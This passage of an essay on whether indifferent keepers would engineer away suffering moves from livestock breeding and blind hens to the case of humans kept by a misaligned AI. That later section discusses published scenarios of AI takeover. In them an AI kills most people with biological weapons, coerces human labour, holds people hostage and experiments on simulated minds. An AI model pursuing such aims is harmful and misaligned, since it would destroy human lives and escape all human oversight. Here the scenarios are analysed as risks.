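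These results fit the idea that the mice didn't mind the pain, but there are other explanations. Avoiding a place takes memory, so a mouse that hated the injection but couldn't connect it with the chamber would behave the same way. Licking is a weak measure too, because the spinal cord can produce some reactions to pain by itself. Shriver accepts that disabling these genes may not remove all the unpleasantness, and that it may not work in pigs or cattle.

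A later proposal would let an animal feel pain until someone switched it off. *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare* (Shriver and McConnachie, 2018) describes research on mice that, like some people born unable to feel pain, have unusually high levels of the body's own painkillers. Blocking those painkillers restores pain, so researchers were trying to produce mice that feel pain normally until they receive a harmless compound. A calf with the same modification could learn to avoid sharp edges and then feel no pain during an operation.

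### Blind hens

Breeding can also change what an animal perceives. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared hens from a naturally blind strain with sighted hens between 20 and 28 weeks of age. The blind hens laid more eggs, ate less and had less damage to their feathers and combs, because they didn't peck each other.

The philosopher Paul Thompson used these birds to pose the blind-chicken problem. If blind hens suffer less from crowding, anyone who cares only about how hens feel should prefer them in a crowded barn. Yet almost everyone Thompson asked thought producing them would be "absolutely horrendous". Thompson extends the problem in *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?* to any use of genetics that makes intensive farming less stressful by dulling an animal's senses, removing its drives or changing its normal behaviour. He calls this disenhancement in *The opposite of human enhancement* (2008).

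It is hard to explain what is wrong with creating hens that are blind from the start. Such a hen never loses its sight, and a sighted hen would have been a different bird. Rollin, who defended traditional husbandry, did not object to changing an animal's nature if that made it happier and harmed no one else. Thompson suggests that people may be objecting to the character of an industry that would do anything to protect its profits. That may be a fair criticism of the industry, but it doesn't show that the hen is worse off.

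Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens’ Challenge*, question whether blind hens suffer less. In one experiment, nearly 30 per cent of chicks from another blind strain died, compared with 4 per cent of sighted chicks, probably because the blind chicks had trouble learning to feed. Blind birds also walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into things. As adults, hens blind from hatching spent 8 per cent of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21 per cent for sighted hens. Blind hens were also less able to stay close to other birds and do things at the same time as them. Sandøe and colleagues think blind hens still need company.

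They suggest that Ali and Cheng's blind hens seemed to be doing well partly because the sighted hens in that study pecked each other so badly. If so, blindness stopped the kind of pecking that costs farmers money, but the hens still had their other needs, and blindness made some of those harder to meet.

### What breeders select for

Breeders can change animals a great deal without editing genes. *Breeding happier animals* (2012) cites an experiment in which researchers fed the same old-fashioned diet to turkeys genetically typical of 1966 and of 2003. The older type grew to 21 pounds and the newer type to 39. The post proposes measuring fear and stress hormones in farm animals and breeding from the calmest.

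One commenter asked for evidence that suffering could be engineered away. Researchers have bred calmer mink and junglefowl, which is some evidence that breeding can reduce fear, but the post gives no evidence that it can reduce pain.

The larger obstacle is that nobody pays breeders for calm animals. American dairy breeders rank bulls by "net merit", an estimate of how many dollars a bull's genes will add to the revenue from a cow. In the version the post quotes, an extra month of productive life is worth $35 and an extra pound of protein $3.41. A foot disease therefore counts against a bull if it reduces his daughters' milk or shortens their productive lives, but not if it only causes them years of pain. A breeder could add a term for welfare, but someone would have to decide how many dollars it was worth.

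Without such a term, breeding can make animals worse off. TABLE's *Selective breeding* summarizes a report that attributes leg disorders and heart disease in fast-growing chickens, and lameness and udder infections in high-yielding cows, to breeding. But CORDIS's *Could we breed animals that don’t mind being eaten?* mentions a company that has started selecting meat chickens for healthy legs, after breeding for rapid growth left many barely able to walk.

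The best example of breeding that helped both hens and farmers comes from the geneticist William Muir. Hens that share a cage can peck each other to death, and the ordinary practice of breeding from the best layers may encourage this. Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs than average but causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer. A breeder who compares individual hens will breed from her, but one who compares whole cages will choose a different cage, because hers lays 30 fewer eggs in total.

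Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, caged hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each family as a group. In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens in shared cages died within a year. By the sixth generation, the figure was 8.8 per cent, and the cages produced more eggs because more hens lived to lay them.

Muir wanted to improve the hens' wellbeing, but a breeder who cared only about eggs would also have had reason to select them this way. The selection did help the hens by sparing them wounds from pecking. The death rate doesn't show whether the gentler hens were also less frustrated by their cages.

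### What gene editing is for now

The best-known gene-edited farm animal is a pig whose altered CD163 gene makes it resistant to porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), a viral disease that causes fever, breathing trouble and premature births. The University of Edinburgh's *Gene-edited pigs approved for US market* puts the cost of PRRS at about £1.75 billion a year in lost revenue in the United States and Europe. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the edit in April 2025, after the breeding company PIC (2025) had spent years developing and testing it.

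Approval has not yet brought the pigs into wide use. In AgNavigator's *Genus PIC awaits FDA OK as global approval push for PRRS-resistant pigs* (2025), a PIC executive said the company wouldn't sell them widely in the United States until Mexico, which buys American pork, had approved them too. Canada has since approved them, but PIC said it was seeking approval in more countries before starting sales. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada (2026) lists Japan, Mexico, China and Australia among them. ISAAA's *U.S. Consumers Show Interest in Learning About CRISPR-Edited Pork* (September 2026) still described edited pork as moving closer to commercialization.

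Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada lists better welfare among the benefits of PRRS-resistant pigs, and these pigs are certainly spared a miserable illness. But sick pigs lose farmers a great deal of money, so even a farmer indifferent to their welfare would want resistant ones. Resistance could also undo part of the welfare gain by making closer confinement possible. Shriver and McConnachie mention that antibiotics probably did this, but they think companies' recent promises on housing make it unlikely with disease-resistant pigs.

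Other edits would make painful procedures unnecessary. Researchers have produced hornless cattle, which farmers wouldn't have to dehorn, and have worked on pigs that wouldn't need to be castrated. They have also made chicken embryos grow short, blunt beaks. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics observes that breeders have historically selected mainly for yield, while the most prominent gene edits in development are supposed to bring large welfare benefits.

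An indifferent farmer might buy such animals to save work, which would also end the pain that the work causes. But the savings are small. Castrating a piglet without pain relief took 32 cents' worth of labour on the Italian farm described earlier. Unless leaving pigs uncastrated brought other benefits, a farmer would pay at most about 32 cents extra for a male that didn't need the operation.

### Why pain-free livestock stayed on paper

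Nine years after Shriver's proposal, Shriver and McConnachie reported that no commercial farm was using animals engineered for better welfare of any kind. Pain-free livestock were still speculative.

Some of the reasons are technical. Genes that matter in mice may matter less in pigs, and pigs take much longer to breed and test. An animal that doesn't mind pain may also injure itself, as people born unable to feel pain do. Shriver replies that the modified mice survived in their cages, and that sows and calves in small pens can hardly hurt themselves. However, this means such animals are suitable mainly for the most restrictive housing.

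The effect on profits is uncertain too. An animal that doesn't learn to avoid hard edges would probably bruise more, and bruises lower the value of meat. But stress lowers the quality of meat, so a calmer animal might be worth more. Shriver also notes that mother mammals with a damaged anterior cingulate stop responding to their young. That might spare a dairy cow some distress when the farmer takes her calf away, but a sow that ignored a squealing piglet underneath her would crush it.

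Many people find the idea of engineering suffering away disgusting, and disgust can make people judge something more harshly. In one experiment that Shriver and McConnachie describe, people who had been hypnotized to feel disgust at particular words later judged actions to be more wrong when the descriptions contained those words. Milder changes may provoke less disgust. In Shriver and McConnachie's own preliminary online survey, most participants accepted genetically modifying cows to be hornless, and telling people that a change was meant to improve welfare seemed to make them more favourable.

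Animal advocates are unlikely to create a market for pain-free meat. *Behind the vail of (lots of) ignorance* discusses a survey in which vegetarians and animal welfare advocates opposed pain-free laboratory animals much more than other people did. Their many reasons included that the animals might still suffer in other ways and that it would be better not to eat them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anaesthe-steak™* also says that fear and anxiety would probably remain, and adds that farmers might take less care of animals they believed couldn't feel pain. It still concludes that less pain would be better than more if intensive farming is going to continue.

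The main reason is probably that producers have too little to gain. Shriver argues that companies would have no cause to resist, because a breeder pays for a genetic change once and gets it free in every later generation. But a company that doesn't care about welfare also needs a reason to pay the first time. If an edit cost $100 million to develop and get through the regulators, saving one cent per bird on 10 billion birds a year would recover that in a year, but an edit that saved nothing per bird would never pay for itself.

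Shriver suggests that "pain-free" meat might attract customers, which would give an indifferent keeper a financial incentive to engineer suffering away. Blind hens are a reason to doubt that breeders would do so. Ali and Cheng reported that these hens laid more eggs on less feed than sighted hens, but almost thirty years later Sandøe and colleagues found that no commercial breeder had adopted them. Poor fertility may partly explain this, since blind cocks had trouble mating, but a breeder would also have had to defend the birds in public.

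### When removing suffering would pay

An indifferent keeper has a reason to remove the capacity for some kind of suffering when

output lost to the suffering > cost of removing it + value of anything the suffering does for the keeper.

An indifferent keeper has reason to engineer suffering away when the suffering loses them more than they would spend on removing it, plus anything they gain from it. The pig disease PRRS meets this condition for the industry as a whole if enough countries approve pigs gene-edited to resist it, because the losses are enormous and the industry gains nothing from the pigs' fever. The pain of castration doesn't meet it when the piglet grows just as well afterwards, because the keeper then loses nothing from the pain. Keepers who use suffering to coerce, such as an overseer with a whip, gain a lot from it and so have less reason to remove it.

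Meeting the condition isn't enough, though, because the keeper may have a cheaper way to stop the losses. Crowding frustrates a hen, her frustration makes her peck, and her pecking kills other hens. The farmer loses money only when hens are injured or die. Suppose that he loses $1 per hen this way and can choose one of these remedies, each of which would end the losses:

| Remedy | Cost per hen | Farmer's gain | Is she still frustrated? |
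|---|---|---|---|
| More space | $1.50 | −$0.50 | No |
| Hens that crowding doesn't frustrate | $0.20 | $0.80 | No |
| Trimmed beaks | $0.05 | $0.95 | Yes |

The keeper trims his hens' beaks. If the cost of unfrustrated hens fell to 2 cents, he would buy those instead. He chooses by price, so the hens' frustration ends only if the cheapest option happens to end it.

We should therefore expect an indifferent keeper to start by removing the signs of distress that cost the keeper money. Signs are easier to reduce than the distress itself, because a breeder can count dead hens but not frustrated ones. Once the signs are gone, the keeper has no reason to check whether the distress is gone too, as in the care homes that quietened residents with drugs.

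Even a breeder who cared about welfare would find it difficult to breed out suffering. Selecting hens that don't flinch and have low stress hormones might produce hens that are less afraid, or hens that are just as afraid but show it less. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post suggests making foie gras from geese modified to gorge themselves, so that nobody has to force-feed them. The reply points out that such a goose might not enjoy eating. People with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that causes overeating, usually don't get great pleasure from food but find it extremely hard to stop. A farmer who only wanted fat livers would have no reason to prefer a goose that enjoyed eating to one that was desperate to eat.

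Sometimes removing a feeling would be cheaper than managing its effects. A cow that is afraid of people can give less milk, be harder to move and be more likely to kick. A keeper who dealt with each of these problems separately might spend more than one who bred cows that weren't afraid. The more ways a feeling costs a keeper money, the more likely he is to remove it.

Rollin proposed that an engineered animal should be no worse off than its parent stock, a rule that would protect animals from changes that hide distress or add to it. Shriver and McConnachie note that this rule is stricter than current policy on ordinary breeding. To follow it, a breeder would have to find out how the animal feels, and an indifferent breeder would follow it only under pressure.

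### Would a more capable keeper build simpler minds?

A keeper who could redesign animals at will might remove both the signs of suffering and the suffering itself. Brains use energy, which the keeper has to supply as feed, and restless animals burn more energy by moving about. A hen's boredom, fear of hawks and urge to dustbathe don't produce eggs. If hens with simpler minds need less feed, a keeper who wants only eggs has reason to keep simplifying their minds.

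Shriver and McConnachie describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Gary Comstock about where this might end. His "chickens" have no eyes, ears, nerve endings or awareness of any kind. They don't need pain to protect them, because they never do anything that could hurt them. If a keeper could produce eggs this way for less, the argument about keepers would no longer apply, because no sentient being would be left to suffer.

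This is a serious objection, and some of the obstacles on today's farms wouldn't affect such a keeper. It might not have to worry about disgusting customers or satisfying regulators. Greater skill would lower the cost of redesigning the animals, and a keeper with billions of them could recover that cost from a tiny saving on each.

The later blind hens show a risk of simplifying an animal that evolved, since many of the chicks couldn't feed themselves properly. A capable keeper could presumably feed them another way. But it would have to replace every useful function of the part it removed, and at some point the next simplification would cost more than it saved in feed.

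A simpler mind may also suffer more. An animal kept for meat has to eat, so hunger could be one of the last feelings a keeper removed. Play, curiosity and the enjoyment of company might be removed early because they use energy and add no weight. Breeding for growth has already given the parents of meat chickens appetites that farmers can't safely satisfy. A bird that felt little except hunger would be simpler than a modern hen and probably worse off. The keeper would remove hunger too only if another way of feeding the bird, such as through a tube, cost less than letting it eat.

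How far a keeper can simplify the minds of the beings it keeps depends on what it wants from them. An animal needs very little mind to produce eggs or meat. A sheepdog has to notice a straying ewe and want to bring her back, and a human worker may have to understand instructions and cope with surprises. The keeper could remove a worker's toothache without losing anything. Removing her dislike of failure might make her stop checking her work, unless the keeper could make her enjoy getting things right just as strongly.

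## Humans kept by a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that kept people for their work might leave their minds mostly intact, as a farmer does with a sheepdog. But it could also keep them for reasons unrelated to work. How kept people would feel depends a good deal on the reason, because the AI could take away anything it didn't need them to have.

### What writers have predicted

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to kill everyone. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they ask what would happen if it had a use for people. They imagine an AI that values symmetry and, for some odd reason, prizes human bodies as examples of it. It could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive or engineering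 even more symmetrical people, and it could keep more of them by using fewer resources to store each one. Farmers who wanted eggs did much the same with hens, crowding them together and breeding faster layers.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that an AI will look after humans because it loves truth, beauty or art. xAI, for example, plans to make its AI care above all about truth and curiosity, on the theory that humans produce truths and are interesting. They reply that such an AI could find truths more efficiently without us, and that if it did use people, it would prefer whichever kind produced the most truth for the least food. They think it is unlikely to keep people even for this purpose, because humans are almost never the most efficient means to anything, and they expect extinction instead.

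This is a good reason to think that an AI wouldn't arrange people's lives for their own benefit, but it doesn't show how people would feel if the AI kept them using as few resources as possible. A hen has to be awake to eat and lay eggs, whereas an AI that wanted only symmetrical human bodies could keep people unconscious.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, treat suffering as a risk separate from extinction and comparable in importance. They note that many people think some lives are worse than death. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most said that being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube would be worse than death, though Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that these answers were mostly predictions, not reports of experience. An AI indifferent to suffering might build worker minds that feel pain,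 if pain were the most efficient way to control them, or run experiments on conscious simulations of people. Most of the victims in these scenarios are new minds rather than people alive today.

Sotala and Gloor also cite an opposing view from a writer named West, that people who cause suffering on farms are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, if growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the same desire for efficiency would end factory farming. West accepts that efficiency could also cause suffering, so the argument doesn't settle whether it would cause suffering or reduce it.

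AI 2027, a fictional forecast from April 2025, has an ending in which almost nobody is left alive to suffer. In 2030 an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 the AI has made creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports of what is going on and "excitedly approving of everything", which satisfies some of the AI's drives.

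### Reasons for keeping people

The table lists five reasons an AI might have for keeping humans, with bargaining split in two because people could serve either as proof of kindness or as hostages. For each case, the last column gives the most doubtful premise of the argument about keepers.

| Reason | Awake? | Unmodified? | Confined? | Coerced? | Most doubtful premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
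| Labour during a transition | Yes | Mostly, if time is short | Perhaps | If force is cheaper than pay | They stay useful while distressed |
| Experiments | Usually | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | None, unless distress spoils the results |
| Information about behaviour | Only if records aren't enough | Yes | Perhaps | Rarely | They stay useful while distressed |
| Bargaining: proof of kindness | Yes | Yes | Not visibly | No | They stay useful while distressed |
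| Bargaining: hostages | Yes | Enough to suffer | Yes | Yes, or used to coerce others | None |
| Distorted preference about humans | Depends on the preference | Probably not | Perhaps | Rarely | They keep the capacity to suffer |

#### Labour

An AI that had just taken power might need people to run mines and power stations until it had enough robots. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI needs human workers in 2028, so it pays them enormous salaries to build its factories and directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029 most people have nothing useful to do, but they live on a luxurious basic income. The AI keeps treating them well because they could still cause trouble and it wants to be sure of winning before it turns on them, which it does a few months later.

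An AI that had already taken control could force people to work instead of paying them. Threats are a poor way to get careful or inventive work, so some people might still do well. The others would be much like enslaved labourers, and the AI might not have time to redesign them before robots replaced them. All the premises could then hold, though perhaps only for a few years.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about an AI that needs human output, even one that gives no weight to human welfare. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much would lose its people to a rival. A single patient AI would still take only part of what people produce, because taking everything would leave less to take later.

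Suppose that people produce 100 units when they keep everything, and that output falls in proportion to the share the AI takes. If it takes 90 per cent, people produce only 10 units and it gets 9. If it takes half, they produce 50 and it gets 25, the most it can get. People keep the other 25, a quarter of what they had before. An AI with no such long-term stake can still take everything people have already made. But Thompson argues that if people refuse to produce more than they need to live on, the AI may have to pay them in advance.

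Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But patience would lead the AI to protect only people's output, not their happiness. An egg farmer is patient in this way when he keeps hens for their eggs instead of eating them. People can also withhold work only if the AI can't force them to do it, and an overseer with a whip can usually force people to work.

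All these protections end when the AI no longer needs what people make. Economists often point out that a country can gain from trade even with one that is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this principle doesn't guarantee that horses would be kept out of glue factories once cars arrived.

Human labour might last much longer if the workers were digital copies of human brains. Sotala and Gloor discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that anxious or unhappy copies might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor note that this depends on happiness happening to be profitable. Evidence from farms suggests that happiness and profit only partly coincide, since fear lowers a cow's milk yield but crowding can raise a barn's profits.

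#### Experiments

An AI might study people to learn how minds like ours work. Bostrom suggests that it could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations and delete them afterwards. It might also estimate how often intelligent life arises elsewhere by simulating the whole history of life on Earth, which would repeat all the suffering of wild animals.

An AI that kept people to study them would have good reason not to modify them, because altered people would give misleading results about ordinary ones. If it wanted to know how people react to fear or grief, it would have to frighten or bereave them. Similarly, the psychologists who gave dogs electric shocks in 1967 needed dogs that found shocks unpleasant.

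The amount of suffering would depend on how many experiments the AI ran. It might learn enough from a few thousand subjects, or it might run billions of experiments because each one used almost none of its resources. Nobody knows whether simulated people would feel anything. If they wouldn't, experiments on them would cause no suffering.

#### Information about human behaviour

Needing information is a weaker reason to keep people awake, because an AI could consult records instead. The AI in the 2027 scenario stores brain scans for "future study or revival", and a stored scan presumably feels nothing until someone runs it. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that an AI might preserve humans as insurance, in case they have qualities it can't reproduce. A frozen archive might also serve that purpose.

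If the AI did need living people, it would probably want them to behave naturally, which miserable prisoners don't. It would then have to give them something like a normal society, as a rancher leaves cattle on the range as long as grass is the cheapest feed. Their lives might be about as good as ours, including whatever illness and grief the AI had no reason to prevent.

#### Bargaining

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a misaligned AI might keep people to impress alien civilisations or their AIs. The AI can't rule out meeting them, and some might distrust an AI that had wiped out its makers. Sparing humanity would use few resources and help protect the AI against that distrust. Treating people generously would be more convincing evidence of good character, since a gesture that requires almost nothing of the AI doesn't prove much.

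In this case the AI benefits from human welfare itself, so even an indifferent AI would provide it, as long as others could check. The post admits that checking may be hard and quotes a friend of the author who asked, "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" Some American nursing homes, facing a similar incentive, gave residents false diagnoses to improve their ratings. An AI could kill everyone and fake the evidence, or keep people in what the post calls a joyless survival.

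People could also serve as hostages. If another powerful agent cared about them, the AI could threaten to hurt them unless that agent gave in. Sotala and Gloor consider having designers give AIs a simple fallback goal, such as reducing suffering, in case their main goal fails. They point out that this well-meant precaution could make such threats more likely, because other AIs could create suffering to control an AI with that goal.

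Using humans as hostages is the most dangerous reason on the list for keeping them, because hostages are useful only if they can suffer. But, as with captives held by other humans, this reason applies only if someone who cares about the hostages might give in to the captor's demands.

#### A distorted preference about humans

Training might leave an AI with a preference that involves people but differs from what people want. For example, after years of being rewarded for pleasing its users, an AI might come to value approval and then make beings that approve more readily than we do, like the creatures in the 2027 scenario.

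An AI that valued only the appearance of approval would have no reason to make sure that these creatures enjoyed their work. It would settle on whichever design produced the right behaviour with the least trouble, as a farmer trims birds' beaks to stop them pecking each other. The resulting creatures might be happy, miserable or unconscious.

*Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, considers an AI that wants to preserve people much as humans want to preserve nature. Humans don't want to preserve everything in nature as it is. Many would stop botfly larvae from burrowing painfully through living animals if they could, or at least provide an anaesthetic. An AI might likewise find some of our mental states abhorrent and make people who never feel loneliness or never enjoy music.

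Removing loneliness would spare people much suffering, so this possibility counts against the prediction that kept humans would be miserable, although it is bad for human autonomy. *Living with AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar engineered "Eden" where people have no unmet needs but also no agency. One commenter doubts that an AI could suppress the drive to have children for generations without damaging people's minds, so even this Eden might contain some frustration.

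### Which differences from farm animals matter

Unlike farmed hens, people kept by an AI could complain to it, organise, sabotage machines and refuse to work. Complaints would help only if the AI cared about them or lost something by ignoring them. Resistance harms the AI's interests, which gives it a reason to prevent distress, but it might find it easier to sedate or kill people. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that humans would fight back against an AI whose industry was killing them, so he expects either few deaths or extinction. If he is right, resistance makes an AI less likely to keep a large, unhappy population.

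A second difference is that an AI may understand welfare far better than a farmer. As on farms, better understanding would end the suffering caused by the keeper's mistakes, but not suffering from other causes. The AI would also know exactly how much people could endure before their work got worse, and how best to hurt a hostage.

An AI's wealth would help the humans it keeps only if the AI cared slightly about their welfare or didn't bother to pursue tiny savings. A pig farmer who makes a profit of a few euros per pig can't afford to give them much more space. An AI with the resources of many stars could house everyone in comfort using a tiny share of them, but if it gives human welfare no weight at all, it gains by saving even a trivial amount. People would also be safe from this kind of neglect if keeping them in good conditions were less trouble for the AI than keeping them in bad ones.

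An AI that could redesign or replace people might remove pain that interfered with their work, or it might breed them for output at the expense of their comfort, as farmers did with meat chickens. It is more likely to dispense with people altogether. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be far fewer cows if humanity could make beef efficiently from simpler ingredients.

Finally, no law or public opinion would constrain an AI that controlled the world. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that farms face pressure to treat animals better only because someone with some power cares directly about the animals. People under a single dominant AI would have nobody like that, unless other AIs or aliens cared about them. In this respect, kept humans would be worse off than hens.

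People can often find pleasure in poor conditions, which gives them an advantage over a hen in a bare cage. Sotala and Gloor mention a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. A mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son. But Sotala and Gloor point out that life satisfaction isn't the same as a lack of suffering. These people also had families, neighbours and religion, which an AI might not leave to the people it kept.

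### Would very slight concern be enough?

Many people who expect an AI takeover to be terrible still think the AI would probably spare most of humanity. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that an AI wouldn't have to care much about people to spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth.

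An AI might care that much for several reasons. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know well, and most of them would make some small sacrifice for weaker creatures. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for acting kindly. Greenblatt adds that aliens or other agents might offer an AI something in return for sparing us. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that an AI would have some small motive of this kind, and about 20 per cent likely that the motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or racing other AIs. That leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that such a motive exists and is enough to protect people from the AI's industry. After including other dangers, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent, and expects about half of all people to die.

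These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. A commenter on the same page puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10 to 15 per cent at most.

How the survivors fare depends a great deal on what the AI cares about. The commenter imagines an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses for itself. It would give up to 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would give those people only the resources needed to keep them alive and, the commenter adds, plausibly happy. Greenblatt similarly says that an AI with a very slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter.

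The AI in the commenter's example gets points only for people's survival, though, so it has no reason to keep anyone happy. Slight concern of the wrong kind could therefore create the situation that the argument is about, in which people stay alive but nobody looks after them. If the AI also valued each person's comfort at even a billionth of a point, everyone's comfort together would be worth 8 points. It would give up eight-thousandths of a star for that, which is still an enormous amount of energy by human standards.

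Yudkowsky and Soares reply that concern for what people actually want is a narrow target. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they list ways an AI that "cares" about people getting what they want might go wrong. It might grant every wish, including one for everyone to die. It might build us a small world that satisfies our desire for revenge as fully as our desire for love. It might put digital copies of everyone in a simulation and leave them alone, letting the first people to master the simulation become permanent dictators. Or it might give nearly all life forms equal weight and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that far outnumber us.

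*Moral extension risk*, a post on LessWrong, describes another way an AI's concern could leave out humans. People usually justify putting humans before animals by pointing to our greater intelligence or richer experience. An AI that learned this reasoning might put more impressive beings before us, and create them using resources we need. The post compares this to planning a dam without adding up the harm to all the squirrels in the valley.

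These examples are a good reason to think that an AI with slight concern for people probably wouldn't give them wonderful lives, but a weaker reason to expect misery. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that shares every human value except a love of novelty, and therefore makes everyone repeat the same best day for ever. That would waste humanity's future, but the day itself might be very pleasant. An AI has to get much less right to avoid making people miserable than to help them flourish. Sotala and Gloor agree that it seems much easier to give AIs goals that avoid causing suffering than to give them all of humanity's values.

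Van Belle suggests that an AI might treat us well, even without being trained to, in the hope that its own, more powerful successors will treat it the same way. He has high confidence in this principle but says that there is no empirical evidence for any of his principles. Such a hope may not be enough to make an AI kind, since many people who hope for mercy from the powerful still eat chicken. It is also hard to see how being kind to humans would affect a successor that didn't care about the precedent.

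### Left alone, or kept as pets

People and animals with conflicting goals have often left each other alone. Divers and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a diver usually swims away because that is easier than killing every jellyfish. Humans ignore plankton, and protect bees because they need them for pollination. Some writers infer that a misaligned AI would probably avoid us, ignore us or cooperate with us. Greater power would make it easier for the AI to destroy us, but also easier to avoid us or work with us, so these writers see no reason why a more powerful AI would be more likely to destroy us.

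The comparison works best for beings that are not in the way. People destroyed the homes of many rainforest animals that were in the way, without having anything against them. An AI that wanted the Earth's surface for solar panels would be in the same position toward humans. The argument is also about relationships between species rather than the lives of individuals. By that measure, people have a good relationship with hens, because they have spread them across the world. Being left alone is also different from being kept, and the animals that people keep for what they yield are mostly those that can't escape.

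A kind owner would be better than an indifferent one. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested that if we were lucky, machines might keep us as pets. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that although cars replaced horses, horses are still around because some people enjoy having them. It says that we don't know how to make an AI feel that way about us.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that we shouldn't want to be pets, even if the owner is kind. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person isn't free if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, without having to consider her interests, even if he never interferes. A dog that can roam the house, for example, can do so only because its owner allows it. Sparrow concludes that a superintelligent AI would make us unfree even if its designers succeeded in making it friendly, because we couldn't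 stop it if it changed its mind.

This objection is about a loss of freedom rather than suffering, so someone who thinks that only feelings matter may reject it. But Sparrow adds that people who know they survive only because a more powerful being lets them may live in fear that it will stop. They would have reason to flatter the AI and avoid annoying it, and would find it hard to plan their lives. Unlike a dog with a kind owner, a person could worry every day that the AI might later change its mind, however well it fed her.
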